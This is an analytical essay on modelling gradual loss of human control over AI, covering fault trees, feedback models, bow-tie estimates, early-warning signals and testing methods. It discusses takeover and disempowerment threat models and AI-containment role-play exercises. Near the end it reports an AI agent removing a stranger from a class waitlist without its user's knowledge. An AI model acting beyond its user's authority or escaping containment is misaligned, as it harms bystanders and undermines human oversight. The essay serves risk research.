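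*Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (Hopkins, 2001) questions Perrow's main example. Eighteen months before the accident, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the cooling. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned about this, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Preventing the accident therefore didn't require anyone to foresee a new interaction. Hopkins's objection is strong for this accident, but it leaves open whether people can learn in time when each failure takes a new form. Perrow's two properties are also hard to measure without knowing which systems later had accidents.

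### What would validate a dynamic model

A model with adjustable numbers can fit almost any smooth curve. Xie and colleagues closely reproduced the observed spread of errors, but they had chosen β and δ for each type of network to match that spread. A better test is to predict data that weren't used to choose the model's numbers.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how errors spread through teams of AI agents. They ran each task with and without an added error, and measured how much each agent's output changed for a given change in its input. They then combined these measurements along the team's lines of communication to predict how far an error would alter the final answer on new tasks. Their predicted ranking of set-ups by vulnerability had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. A simpler statistical method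 that left out the individual agents reached 0.47, so modelling the connections seems to help. But the predicted sizes of the effects could be wrong even if the ranking is good, and the study tested only errors that the researchers had planted.

De Marzo and colleagues also used the measured conformity and preference of individual agents to predict how many stubborn agents would tip a group. The groups tipped close to the predicted points.

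In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated 847 workflows and reported that the success rate was 87% in stable systems and 51% in those that had drifted. Rath treats some of the results as validating the idea of drift, but he took the "ground truth" from the simulation's own settings, so the results illustrate his assumptions and can't confirm them. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), which simulates people who lose skills by delegating to AI, is more careful and describes its validity as "structural and diagnostic rather than predictive".

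Models of slow decline in real organisations are much harder to test. Jackson and colleagues note that sources disagree widely about the damage from past incidents, which makes it difficult to check a model against history. They add that as AI becomes part of ordinary operations, researchers will no longer have cases without it for comparison. Several companies could still test the reviewer model fairly by planting test actions every month, publishing a forecast after three months of their reviewers' catch rates at twelve months, and then comparing it with the actual rates. If a forecast of no change were just as accurate, including the feedback loop would not have improved the prediction.

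### Do warning signs come before tipping points?

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small change leads to a large one that is hard to reverse. Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009) that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If half of a disturbance remains after each week, the system takes one week to get halfway back to normal. If 90% remains, it takes almost seven weeks, and if 99% remains, more than a year. When recovery is slow, new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded, so measurements vary more widely and each week looks more like the last. At 90%, the variance is about four times as large as at 50%.

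There is some good evidence that warning signs can appear before a gradually changing system shifts. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) slowly added predatory fish to a lake in the American Midwest and left a similar lake alone. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. However, the researchers knew what they were altering and what to measure, and organisations usually don't.

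Other results are less encouraging. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings (2012) showed that looking only at systems that have collapsed makes the signs seem more reliable than they are, because chance fluctuations can produce a similar pattern before a collapse that had no gradual build-up. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen (2010) found no such signs before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age. They attributed the warmings to random shocks, which can push a system over a threshold it wasn't approaching. De Marzo's stubborn agents could also push a group over a threshold this way if they all arrived at once.

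Akkil and colleagues suggest that early data could predict what happens to a population of agents, because their towns had visibly diverged within the first week. They didn't test this on new towns. In one of the five towns, all the agents were dead by the fourth day, so that town's first-week data already included the outcome.

Warning signs of this kind also require a threshold. The reviewer's catch rate falls by the same proportion every month and never reaches a threshold, so there is no reason to expect the fluctuations to grow. The number of catches, which managers are most likely to watch, looks more and more reassuring all year. The theory is more useful for a backlog like the one in Rudolph and Repenning's model, but waiting for natural disturbances could take years. The company could instead create a small disturbance, for example by closing the review desk for an afternoon and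 timing how long the queue takes to return to normal. If the queue takes twice as long to recover in the same test six months later, the company has a reason to add staff, even if it doesn't know where the threshold is.

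## Gradual loss of control under each method

A company whose reviewer catches less each month can still reverse the decline by changing how it sets the reviewer's hours, but a society may find a similar decline much harder to reverse. Two accounts describe how societies could gradually lose control over AI. In one, people lose influence over their institutions, perhaps while growing richer. In the other, many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses after one more shock. Both could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

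### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the first account in six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
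3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread to the rest.
6. If they all drift away from human interests together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

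The argument depends mostly on the second step. For over a century, about 60% of national output in the United States has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies therefore need people as both workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than their deliberate choices do, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

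States need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Officials can refuse an order, and soldiers may be unwilling to attack the population they come from. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which depend less on their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its people or listen to them.

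Influence between systems can do harm as well as good. A healthy state might correct an unhealthy economy, or the reverse, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to sway both governments and public attitudes. Repairing one system can also make people more dependent on another. Suppose AI takes most people's jobs and the government supports them from taxes on AI profits. The people have an income again, but they now depend on the government, which no longer relies on them for tax revenue.

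The final step is the least certain, and someone could accept the first five and still doubt it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. People would go from relative to absolute disempowerment only if AI systems or their owners outbid them for land, energy and materials, and governments let this happen.

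### Accumulated damage and a trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions wear down a society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. The blackouts crash the financial markets, and riots follow among people already divided by disinformation. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

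A healthier world might have recovered from a similar attack. Suppose that shocks of size 20 or more hit a society once in 100 years on average, shocks of size 10 or more once in 20 years, and shocks of size 5 or more once in 5 years. A society that can withstand anything below 20 has about a 1% chance of collapse each year. If its resilience falls to 10, the same shocks raise that chance to about 5%, and at 5 they raise it to about 20%. An event tree that started from the cyberattack would treat this fragility as given, although most of the risk comes from it.

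Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from three claims. AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. These harms will interact, so that their combined effect is much greater than the sum of their separate effects. The total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. The claim about interaction has a simple form:

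harm(A and B together) > harm(A alone) + harm(B alone)

Suppose a cyberattack on a hospital would do €10 million of damage, and a false rumour that the hospital is unsafe would do €5 million. If both happen in the same week, the hospital can't reach its patients to deny the rumour, and the damage comes to €40 million. Estimating each harm separately would miss the extra €25 million.

Bales assumes that power stays spread among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. His argument therefore doesn't depend on a superintelligent machine seizing power. He deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong and sets aside benefits such as better cyber defence. He claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate. This is a good reason to study interactions, but it doesn't indicate how large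 they are. Some interactions reduce harm, as when one attack prompts people to make the next one harder to carry out.

### One government, four analyses

A hypothetical government comes to rely on AI in three ways. AI systems advise its ministers and decide benefit claims, and taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages. All the numbers below are invented.

| Method | Where the analyst starts | Where the analysis ends |
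| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal chain | The benefits ministry adopts an AI system | Voters can't change how the government works |
| Fault tree | The government fails to reverse a harmful benefits rule within two years | The basic events that could together cause this |
| Control loop | The losses to prevent, and the people who should prevent them | Reasons why those people might not act |
| Feedback model | Today's reliance on AI | Reliance in each later year |

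**Causal chain.** Suppose the ministry adopts the system (90%) and then dismisses the staff who used to decide claims (60%). Ministers come to depend on AI to judge the results (50%), AI profits replace wages as the main source of tax (30%), and voters fail to win back control (50%). Each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the whole chain is:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 4%

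The chain puts the steps in order and suggests early places to intervene, such as keeping some trained staff. However, the change in taxes may not be a necessary step. If voters would fail half the time even without it, the figure rises from 4% to 13.5%. The chain also omits how later steps affect earlier ones. For example, a government that depends on taxes from AI companies has an extra reason to replace more of its staff.

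**Fault tree.** The harmful rule could survive in three ways:

- The AI's advice overlooks the harm, and the government has no independent experts left.
- The ministry has no staff who could run the benefits system by hand, and no other supplier could take over.
- The government can't risk losing the tax that its AI supplier pays.

If the chance is 50% each for the faulty advice and the lack of another supplier, 20% each for the loss of experts and the loss of trained staff, and 10% for the tax problem, then each minimal cut set has a 10% chance. With all the events independent, the chance that the rule survives is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. But if a round of job cuts removes both the experts and the trained staff, that chance rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 78%.

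Losing people appears in two of the tree's three combinations, which is why it does so much damage. But an analyst looking for malfunctions would find none in the job cuts. The ministry made them lawfully and on purpose, perhaps because the AI decided claims faster and more accurately than the staff did. The tree also can't predict whether the government will make the cuts.

**Control loop.** Voters control the ministers, who control the ministry, and information about the results flows back to voters and ministers. An analyst using STPA might find that the AI system that applies the rule also writes the reports ministers read. Less obviously, tax revenue also carries information. Suppose the government collects €100 billion a year, €60 billion of it from wages. A policy that lowers wages by a tenth then costs the treasury €6 billion, and somebody will want to know why. If only €10 billion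 comes from wages, the same policy costs €1 billion, which is much easier to miss.

This captures the unplanned influence that Kulveit and colleagues consider very important and that the chain and the fault tree above leave out. The control diagram doesn't show how likely or how fast the change would be. It also assumes the analyst knows who controls whom, which can be unclear when control runs both ways. Voters control the government at elections, but a government that provides most people's income also has a good deal of control over voters.

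**Feedback model.** Let r be the share of government work that nobody could do without AI, and suppose it starts at 10%. Officials who lose practice hand over more work, so each year r grows by 0.4 × r × (1 − r). Voters, courts and unions push back. If their strength stays the same, they reduce r by 0.2 × r each year. If they lose leverage as the government needs people less, they reduce it by only 0.2 × r × (1 − r).

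| Pushback | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40% | 85% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| Constant strength | 20% | 32% | 47% | 50% |
| Weaker as reliance grows | 22% | 43% | 85% | 100% |

If pushback stays constant, people keep half of the government's work within their abilities, but if it weakens, they eventually keep none. After five years, the two cases differ by only two percentage points, which is too little for any real measurement of r to detect reliably.

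The model represents speed and mutual influence, but it merges advice, administration and revenue into one number. It doesn't show whether people would be badly off at 100%, since the benefits system might work very well. It also produces smooth curves, so representing Kasirzadeh's collapse would require adding shocks and a limit to what society can withstand.

### When has a society lost control?

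The fault tree needed a precise top event, and the two-year limit was arbitrary. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) offer a stricter endpoint, permanent disempowerment, which they define as humanity losing both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of restoring it. They stress that delegating decisions doesn't meet this definition by itself, because people may still be able to overrule or replace the system they delegated to.

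This distinction is useful, but an analyst can't observe when a loss becomes permanent, and can only estimate how long it would take to reverse. Suppose the benefits ministry would need three months to return to deciding claims by hand if it started today, one year if it started in year five, and three years if it started in year ten. If the limit on reversal time is two years, the top event happens sometime between year five and year ten. If the limit is five years, it hasn't happened by year ten. The ministry may cross either limit without any noticeable event that would prompt an investigation or an alarm.

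Choosing what counts as a catastrophe also involves values. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as a catastrophe even if people remain comfortable. Barrett and Baum, in their fault tree for superintelligence, assumed that losing control of the future is not a catastrophe in itself. Two analysts could therefore make the same predictions and still assign very different probabilities to catastrophe.

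### A pathway through lost jobs

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) turns the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' account into a pathway from hazard to harm. The hazard is AI with general capabilities. Companies use it widely, it displaces workers, and people can no longer afford what they need to survive. The final consequence in the pathway is a loss of autonomy.

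Chin points out that intervening early in this pathway is difficult because most people want the capabilities that make up the hazard. He therefore looks for remedies later in the pathway, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. This is a sensible response to poverty, but it may not preserve autonomy. If the state meets those needs by taxing AI, it ends the pathway to poverty but increases the dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. An analyst who follows one chain to one harm can easily miss how a remedy affects another part of the system.

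The method also seems poorly matched to Chin's description of the risk. He classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear and involving many agents, and recommends STPA for non-linear risks, but his pathway runs in one direction from capability to harm. His classification is also slightly inconsistent, because his discussion describes the risk as "variable" in whether it comes from competent or incompetent AI, while his summary table lists it as competent. Such differences matter if a regulator uses the categories to choose precautions.

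Chin cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. US share prices fell and recovered within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion, after a large sell order set off further selling by automated traders. Markets had moved to automated trading over years, so the case illustrates how a slow change can make a sudden failure possible. It fits Kasirzadeh's account better than that of Kulveit and colleagues, but it is weak evidence for a lasting loss of control under either, because the market recovered so quickly.

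Chin doesn't estimate any probabilities and acknowledges that each pathway covers only one scenario.

### A bow-tie model to 2070

A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree on the left to an event tree on the right at a central top event. In one such model, published in June 2026 without peer review, the top event is the loss of human control over advanced AI that can pursue its own strategies. The modellers estimated a 12.8% chance of this by 2070, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%.

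The left side contains six threats, each with two or three barriers. For an AI that seeks power, for example, the modellers multiply the probability of the threat by the chance that each barrier fails:

0.18 × 0.50 × 0.55 × 0.40 ≈ 2%

They do the same for the other five threats and add the results. The right side covers six possible consequences, such as infrastructure collapse or human disempowerment.

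The modellers took their inputs from surveys, books, reports and online discussions, but they repeatedly concede in their notes that no source gives the number they used. They inferred the 18% for power-seeking partly from a survey in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5%. For the 60% failure rate of containment, they drew on role-playing exercises in which a person pretended to be an AI and tried to talk a guard into releasing it. They also note that their result agrees with expert surveys, but one of those surveys supplied several of the inputs, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

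The modellers treat all the barriers as independent and the threats as mutually exclusive. With their central inputs, this gives a total of about 12.4%. Without the assumption of independence, the same inputs would allow any total from 0% to about 38%. The total would be zero if the barriers against each threat never all failed together, and about 38% if they failed together as often as their separate failure rates allow.

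This assumption is hard to defend because better alignment methods (ways of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) appear as a barrier against three of the threats. If those methods fail against one threat, they may well fail against the others.

The 90% range is narrow because the simulation draws each input independently, so high values tend to cancel low ones. But experts who are too optimistic about one threat may be too optimistic about all of them. When the modellers moved all six threat probabilities to the bottom or top of their ranges, the total became 8.2% or 17.9%, well outside the 90% range. Moving every input on the left side the same way gives about 4% or 30%. The narrow range therefore reflects the assumption of independence much more than what anyone knows about AI.

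The modellers report an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if people lose control, and mistakenly take this as a sign that precautions would limit the damage. Their formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so the low score is no reason to think that the consequences would be mild. Dividing the score by that chance gives about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds the scores of all six consequences.

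The model also leaves out most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. It includes human disempowerment only as a result of losing control over a strategic AI, so it omits cases where people are disempowered while every AI system does what its owner wants. Even a perfect estimate of this top event's probability would not cover the government that can no longer run its own benefits system.

### Would people push back?

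Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out the social mechanisms that would change their course. By "social singularity" he means an upheaval that people cause because they expect very advanced AI to arrive. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues treat society as a passive audience for technology. In his view, the feedback loops they describe only worsen the harm and never slow it.

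Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI use during its 2023 strike. Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. For instance, the European Union's tradition of job protection and social security might soften the effects of AI, while China's government could impose tighter controls.

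The charge about feedback is overstated, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and protest. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these will lose their force, which corresponds to weakening pushback in the feedback model. But neither account estimates how strong the pushback would be or how fast it would weaken, and the outcome depends on both. Jedlička is right that their argument needs more than a general appeal to incentives.

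His examples are also inconclusive. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Screenwriters could strike effectively because the studios needed them, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when employers no longer need people. Resistance could also provoke the kind of conflict that might trigger the collapse Kasirzadeh describes.

Differences between countries are a stronger objection. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that is global and permanent, so a single powerful country whose people kept control would contradict it. They reply that countries that hold back from AI may lose economic and military power to those that don't. This is plausible for weapons but much less obvious for benefit claims, where keeping a few hundred extra officials costs a country little.

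### Would institutions notice and correct the problem?

Institutions sometimes correct slow harms that have no single dramatic event. In 1974, scientists proposed that industrial chemicals used in refrigerators might destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out these chemicals, and it took effect two years later. Chin uses this as a precedent for the environmental risks of AI, but it is also relevant to gradual loss of control because it shows that countries can cooperate against a danger that builds up over decades.

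Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why noticing a gradual loss of control might not be enough to stop it. The economy could grow quickly and public services improve while people lose influence, so the usual measures would look good. Companies that profit from replacing people would use some of those profits to influence governments and public opinion. Everyone would have a strong reason to evade rules that sacrificed a lot of economic value.

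The loss of ozone didn't weaken the governments that had to act. But if a loss of control over AI reduces the power of voters and officials, they become less able to correct it, so correcting it early is much more valuable than correcting it late. This doesn't show that institutions will fail to act while they still can.

Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that societies have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread fast, but most economies and supply chains recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be irreversible.

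### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

A permanent loss of control would happen at most once, and until it did, defenders of the hypothesis could always claim that it was still coming. Kasirzadeh's version is especially flexible because it allows for setbacks and recoveries. She responds to the objection that her account is too complex by arguing that the complexity makes it more realistic and points to what people should monitor. But a more realistic account isn't necessarily easier to test. She acknowledges that researchers still have to develop suitable dynamic models, check them against history and find warning signs.

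The individual steps are easier to test than the final outcome. If governments serve their citizens partly because they need them, then governments that need them less should serve them worse. Rentier states, which get much of their revenue from resources such as oil rather than from taxes, provide a rough test, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them in support. Norway is a counterexample, since it earns a great deal from oil and remains democratic. It was a democracy long before it found the oil, so it may show that established institutions can survive a change in revenue. That would be encouraging for today's democracies, but Norwegians still do their country's work, and people in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario might not.

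Researchers could also measure pushback directly, by recording how often voters, courts or officials try to change an automated government system and how often they succeed. Measuring reliance on AI wouldn't distinguish constant from weakening pushback early, because both produced almost the same reliance after five years in the feedback model. If the success rate stayed high in governments that rely heavily on AI, that would count against the third of Kulveit and colleagues' six steps.

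### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for each part of society:

- In the economy, they would track the shares of output that go to labour and to AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes.
- In culture, they would track how much widely consumed content comes from AI and how many people have close relationships with AI systems.
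- In politics, they would track the complexity of laws and the role of AI in courts, policy and security.

Most of these indicators measure how much people use AI, not how much control they have lost. A ministry could draft every letter with AI and stop tomorrow without much trouble, while another might use AI for a single task that no one can do without it. Laws can also become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI.

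Measuring how easily people could stop relying on AI would be more informative. The imagined government could switch off its benefits system for one day each year and count how many claims its staff can decide. It could also give ministers some deliberately flawed AI advice, with a safeguard against anyone acting on it, and record how often they notice the flaws. Counting how often ministers reject the advice would be as ambiguous as the company's count of stopped actions.

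**Counts of incidents.** The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, collects cases of AI systems acting outside their users' control. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. In one, an AI agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a fitness class to get its user a place, without asking or telling the user. Such reports are useful evidence that AI systems behave this way outside laboratories, and they can reveal kinds of behaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

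They don't show how often such behaviour happens. The Observatory relies on what users post on the social network X, so the count depends on three quantities:

reported cases = tasks given to AI × share that go wrong × share that users report

Suppose people give AI agents 300 million tasks in a month, 1 in 10,000 goes wrong in this way, and users report 1 in 100 of those. That makes 300 reports. Halving any one of the number of tasks, the rate of misbehaviour or the rate of reporting would give 150. The rise from June to July could therefore reflect more tasks, more frequent misbehaviour, more reporting or a mixture. News of the Hugging Face incident also came out in July and may have made people more likely to post about their own experiences.

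AI companies could supply the number of tasks, and a fixed group of users who agreed to report every case would keep the third quantity fairly steady. With both, a doubling would be much stronger evidence that AI systems had become harder to control.

Even then, the count would mainly cover active loss of control, in which an AI system does something its user didn't want. It would miss officials who approve whatever the AI recommends, because they have nothing to report. If people also check their AI systems less carefully as they come to rely on them, they will notice fewer problems, and reports could fall even as control weakens.

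## Combinations of failures and the search for intervention points

A government that has come to rely on AI could keep trained staff, employ independent experts, find a second supplier or change how it raises taxes. It can adopt or skip each measure, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible packages, including doing nothing. With 20 candidate measures, it would have 1,048,576. If evaluating each package took one minute of computing time, evaluating them all would take about two years.

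The number of combinations of failures grows in the same way. For n factors, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples and 2ⁿ combinations of any size.

| Factors | Pairs | Triples | Combinations of any size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | About 10³⁰ |

Jackson and colleagues give the number of pairs as a practical reason to keep models small, since someone may have to estimate a correlation for each pair of uncertain quantities. Tables of conditional probabilities grow even faster. In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no variable with 10 yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 conditional probabilities, which would take an expert about 17 hours at one minute each.

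A common shortcut, the noisy-OR model, needs only 10 numbers. For each parent, the expert estimates the chance p that it would cause the result by itself. The model then combines the causes that are present:

P(result) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

If one cause has a 30% chance of producing the result and another has a 20% chance, the formula gives the two together a 44% chance, because it assumes that each cause acts separately. If the two together produce the result 90% of the time, the formula misses the interaction the analyst was looking for. The expert can correct that entry by hand, but must know which of the 45 pairs needs correcting.

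### When exact calculation is hard

A risk can be easy to calculate even when a huge number of failure combinations could cause it. Suppose each of the company's three safeguards can fail in ten ways of its own. Instead of listing the 1,000 combinations in which all three fail, the analyst can work out each safeguard's overall chance of failure and multiply the three results.

This works because no cause appears under more than one safeguard. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2023), in *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials*, explains that the calculation is fast if every event feeds only one gate, and proves that it is NP-hard if events can feed several. Nobody has found a method that solves any NP-hard problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

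His example is a small aircraft with two engines and one fuel tank. Each engine stops if its own rotor fails (40%) or the tank is empty (30%), so each stops with a probability of 58%. Multiplying 58% by 58% gives a 34% chance of losing both, which is wrong because the engines share the tank. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's method leaves the shared event as a letter, F, for as long as it might appear twice:

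one engine stops: 0.4 + 0.6F

both engines stop: (0.4 + 0.6F)² = 0.16 + 0.48F + 0.36F²

Both factors of F refer to the same empty tank, so F² is the same as F, and the expression becomes 0.16 + 0.84F. Substituting 0.3 for F gives the correct answer, 41%. The shared causes that weaken safeguards also make the risk harder to calculate, because each additional shared event can double the number of terms. The method is fast with few shared events but can become very slow with many.

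**Binary decision diagrams.** The standard exact method uses a binary decision diagram (BDD). A program takes one event at a time, splits the problem into the case where the event happens and the case where it doesn't, and merges any branches that lead to the same remaining problem. For the company's shared log, given that the agent has started an unauthorised action:

P(action gets through) = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.001999

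The two terms cover the cases where logging fails and where it works. Together they give the same 1.999 actions a year as before, using five decision points instead of the 32 combinations of the five events.

The order of the events can greatly affect the size of the diagram. For example, suppose a burglar can get into a building with ten doors if the lock and the alarm on the same door both fail. If the program considers each lock next to its own alarm, the diagram has 20 decision points. If it considers all the locks before any of the alarms, the diagram has 2,046, because it needs a separate branch for almost every set of broken locks. Finding the best order is NP-hard, though programs have rules of thumb that often work. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg notes that BDDs seldom reach their maximum size in practice, and the benchmark trees in *BDDs Strike Back* have up to 1,567 basic events.

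**Modules.** A part of the tree that shares no events with the rest is a module, which a program can calculate separately and replace with a single event. Splitting thirty events into three modules of ten reduces the number of combinations from over a billion to 1,024 per module. *BDDs Strike Back* also uses modules to mix methods. It uses Markov models to analyse the parts that depend on event order or spares, then puts the results into an ordinary fault tree. This works best when the time-dependent parts are low in the tree, for instance inside single components. In the government that relies on AI, changes over time affect tax revenue, staff and voters together, so there may be no such part to separate.

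### What analysts lose by dropping rare combinations

Many programs approximate the result by listing the minimal cut sets and adding up their probabilities. To keep the list manageable, they drop every combination whose probability is below a set threshold, which is called truncation.

The remaining combinations can still give a very wrong total. *Can We Trust PSA?* (Epstein and Rauzy, 2010, the online version of a 2005 article) gives the example of an analyst who keeps 1,000 combinations with a probability of one in a billion each, and drops a million that are each 100 times less likely. The kept combinations add up to one in a million and the dropped ones to ten in a million, so the analyst has counted only an eleventh of the risk.

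Adding probabilities causes an error in the opposite direction. If six pumps each fail with a probability of 10%, and the system stops when any three fail, there are 20 minimal cut sets with a probability of 0.1% each. Their sum is 2%, but the exact probability is 1.585%. An exact correction would subtract the overlaps between pairs of cut sets, add back those between triples and so on, for over a million terms. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) describes this full correction as hard to implement for large trees. Stopping after the pairs gives about 1%, which is too low.

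Epstein and Rauzy used BDDs to calculate exact results for all 181 accident sequences in a large nuclear model, and compared them with the usual approximations. The approximations were wrong in a significant proportion of cases. The errors also affected the ranking of components, though less than they affected accident frequencies. One model can't show how common such errors are, as Epstein and Rauzy acknowledge, but nobody could measure the errors before exact results were available.

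A truncated list can give an accurate enough total but the wrong importance for a component, so rankings need a separate check. Suppose the company's analyst drops every combination expected less than once in ten years, and one administrator's account appears in 50 of the dropped combinations, each expected once in 50 years. Together, these 50 add one harmful action a year to the two a year expected from the combinations still on the list. The account contributes a third of the real total, but its importance in the truncated list is zero. Duflot, Bérenguer and colleagues (2009), in *A min cut-set-wise truncation procedure for importance measures computation*, argue that analysts have to re-examine the cut-off when they want importance measures as well as a total. Čepin, in *Method for Setting up the Truncation Limit of Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, reports that setting the cut-off more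 carefully can reduce errors in these measures by more than a factor of ten.

An unknown shared cause is worse, because the analyst decides which combinations to drop using probabilities that assume independence. Six independent failures with a probability of 1 in 10 each have a joint probability of one in a million. If a tenth of the occurrences of each failure come from a cause that produces all six, the joint probability is about 1 in 100. An analyst who assumes independence would underestimate that probability by a factor of 10,000 and could discard the combination as negligible.

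Current nuclear software combines both approaches. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2026), in *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities*, describe RiskSpectrum, a program their company makes. It calculates the most important combinations with a BDD and approximates the rest. If the diagram gets too large, the program approximates more of the combinations.

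This method works less well for strong earthquakes, which make many components likely to fail at once, so no short list of combinations accounts for nearly all the risk. Assuming that such an earthquake always damages the reactor core is cautious, but it makes every safety measure look useless during the earthquake, so the analyst can no longer compare them. Bäckström and colleagues propose grouping the less important combinations into modules and including these in the diagram. If many of a society's safeguards have already weakened, there could similarly be too many likely combinations of failures for any short list to cover.

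Boufenar and Merrouche (2025), in *Application of Binary Decision Diagram Approach for Fault Tree Quantification*, consider the usual cut-set method fully sufficient in most cases for ordinary reactor faults. Most AI risk models are much smaller than reactor models, so computing power isn't the main obstacle to analysing them. Their input estimates are far less certain, and calculating the result exactly doesn't make those estimates more accurate.

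### Most software failures need only a few conditions

The search is much easier if most combinations don't matter, and research on software provides good evidence that most don't. A device with 20 inputs, each with 10 possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations of settings, far too many to test. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined how many conditions had to coincide before a program failed. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the number is two.

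One study analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier research. Testing every pair of settings could have found 97% of the faults behind 109 medical device recalls, and the most complicated fault needed four conditions. In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six.

Testers can exploit this because one test covers many pairs at once. A printer that prints in colour or black, on one side or two, in draft or fine quality has eight combinations of settings. Four print jobs are enough to include every pair:

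- colour, one side, draft
- colour, two sides, fine
- black, one side, fine
- black, two sides, draft

For the device with 20 inputs, about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of four values. Kuhn and colleagues call such testing "pseudoexhaustive" when testers must group continuous values, such as temperatures, into ranges.

The medical study covered 342 recalls, but 233 of the reports had too little detail to use. Failures with complicated triggers may be harder to describe, so the usable reports may underrepresent them. In the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, pair testing found over 80% of certain planning faults but only about half of the faults in the engine and interface.

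The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, called the early data "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*. Its later page *Our Research Program* says that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved at most six variables. This strongly supports the pattern in ordinary software, though NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that testing such combinations can't guarantee finding every defect.

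The company could use the same idea to test its safeguards. Suppose an unauthorised action can vary in 20 yes-or-no ways, such as whether it happens at night or involves a large file. Eight well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of conditions. The company would have to test each one many times, because a reviewer who catches an action once may miss it the next time.

### Do the same limits apply to societies and adaptive AI?

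Kuhn and colleagues warned that their result may not hold where failures depend on sequences of events, and asked for more studies even of other kinds of software. In a society, order and duration matter a great deal. A ministry that loses its trained staff can rehire them after a month, but after ten years it may have nobody left to teach their replacements.

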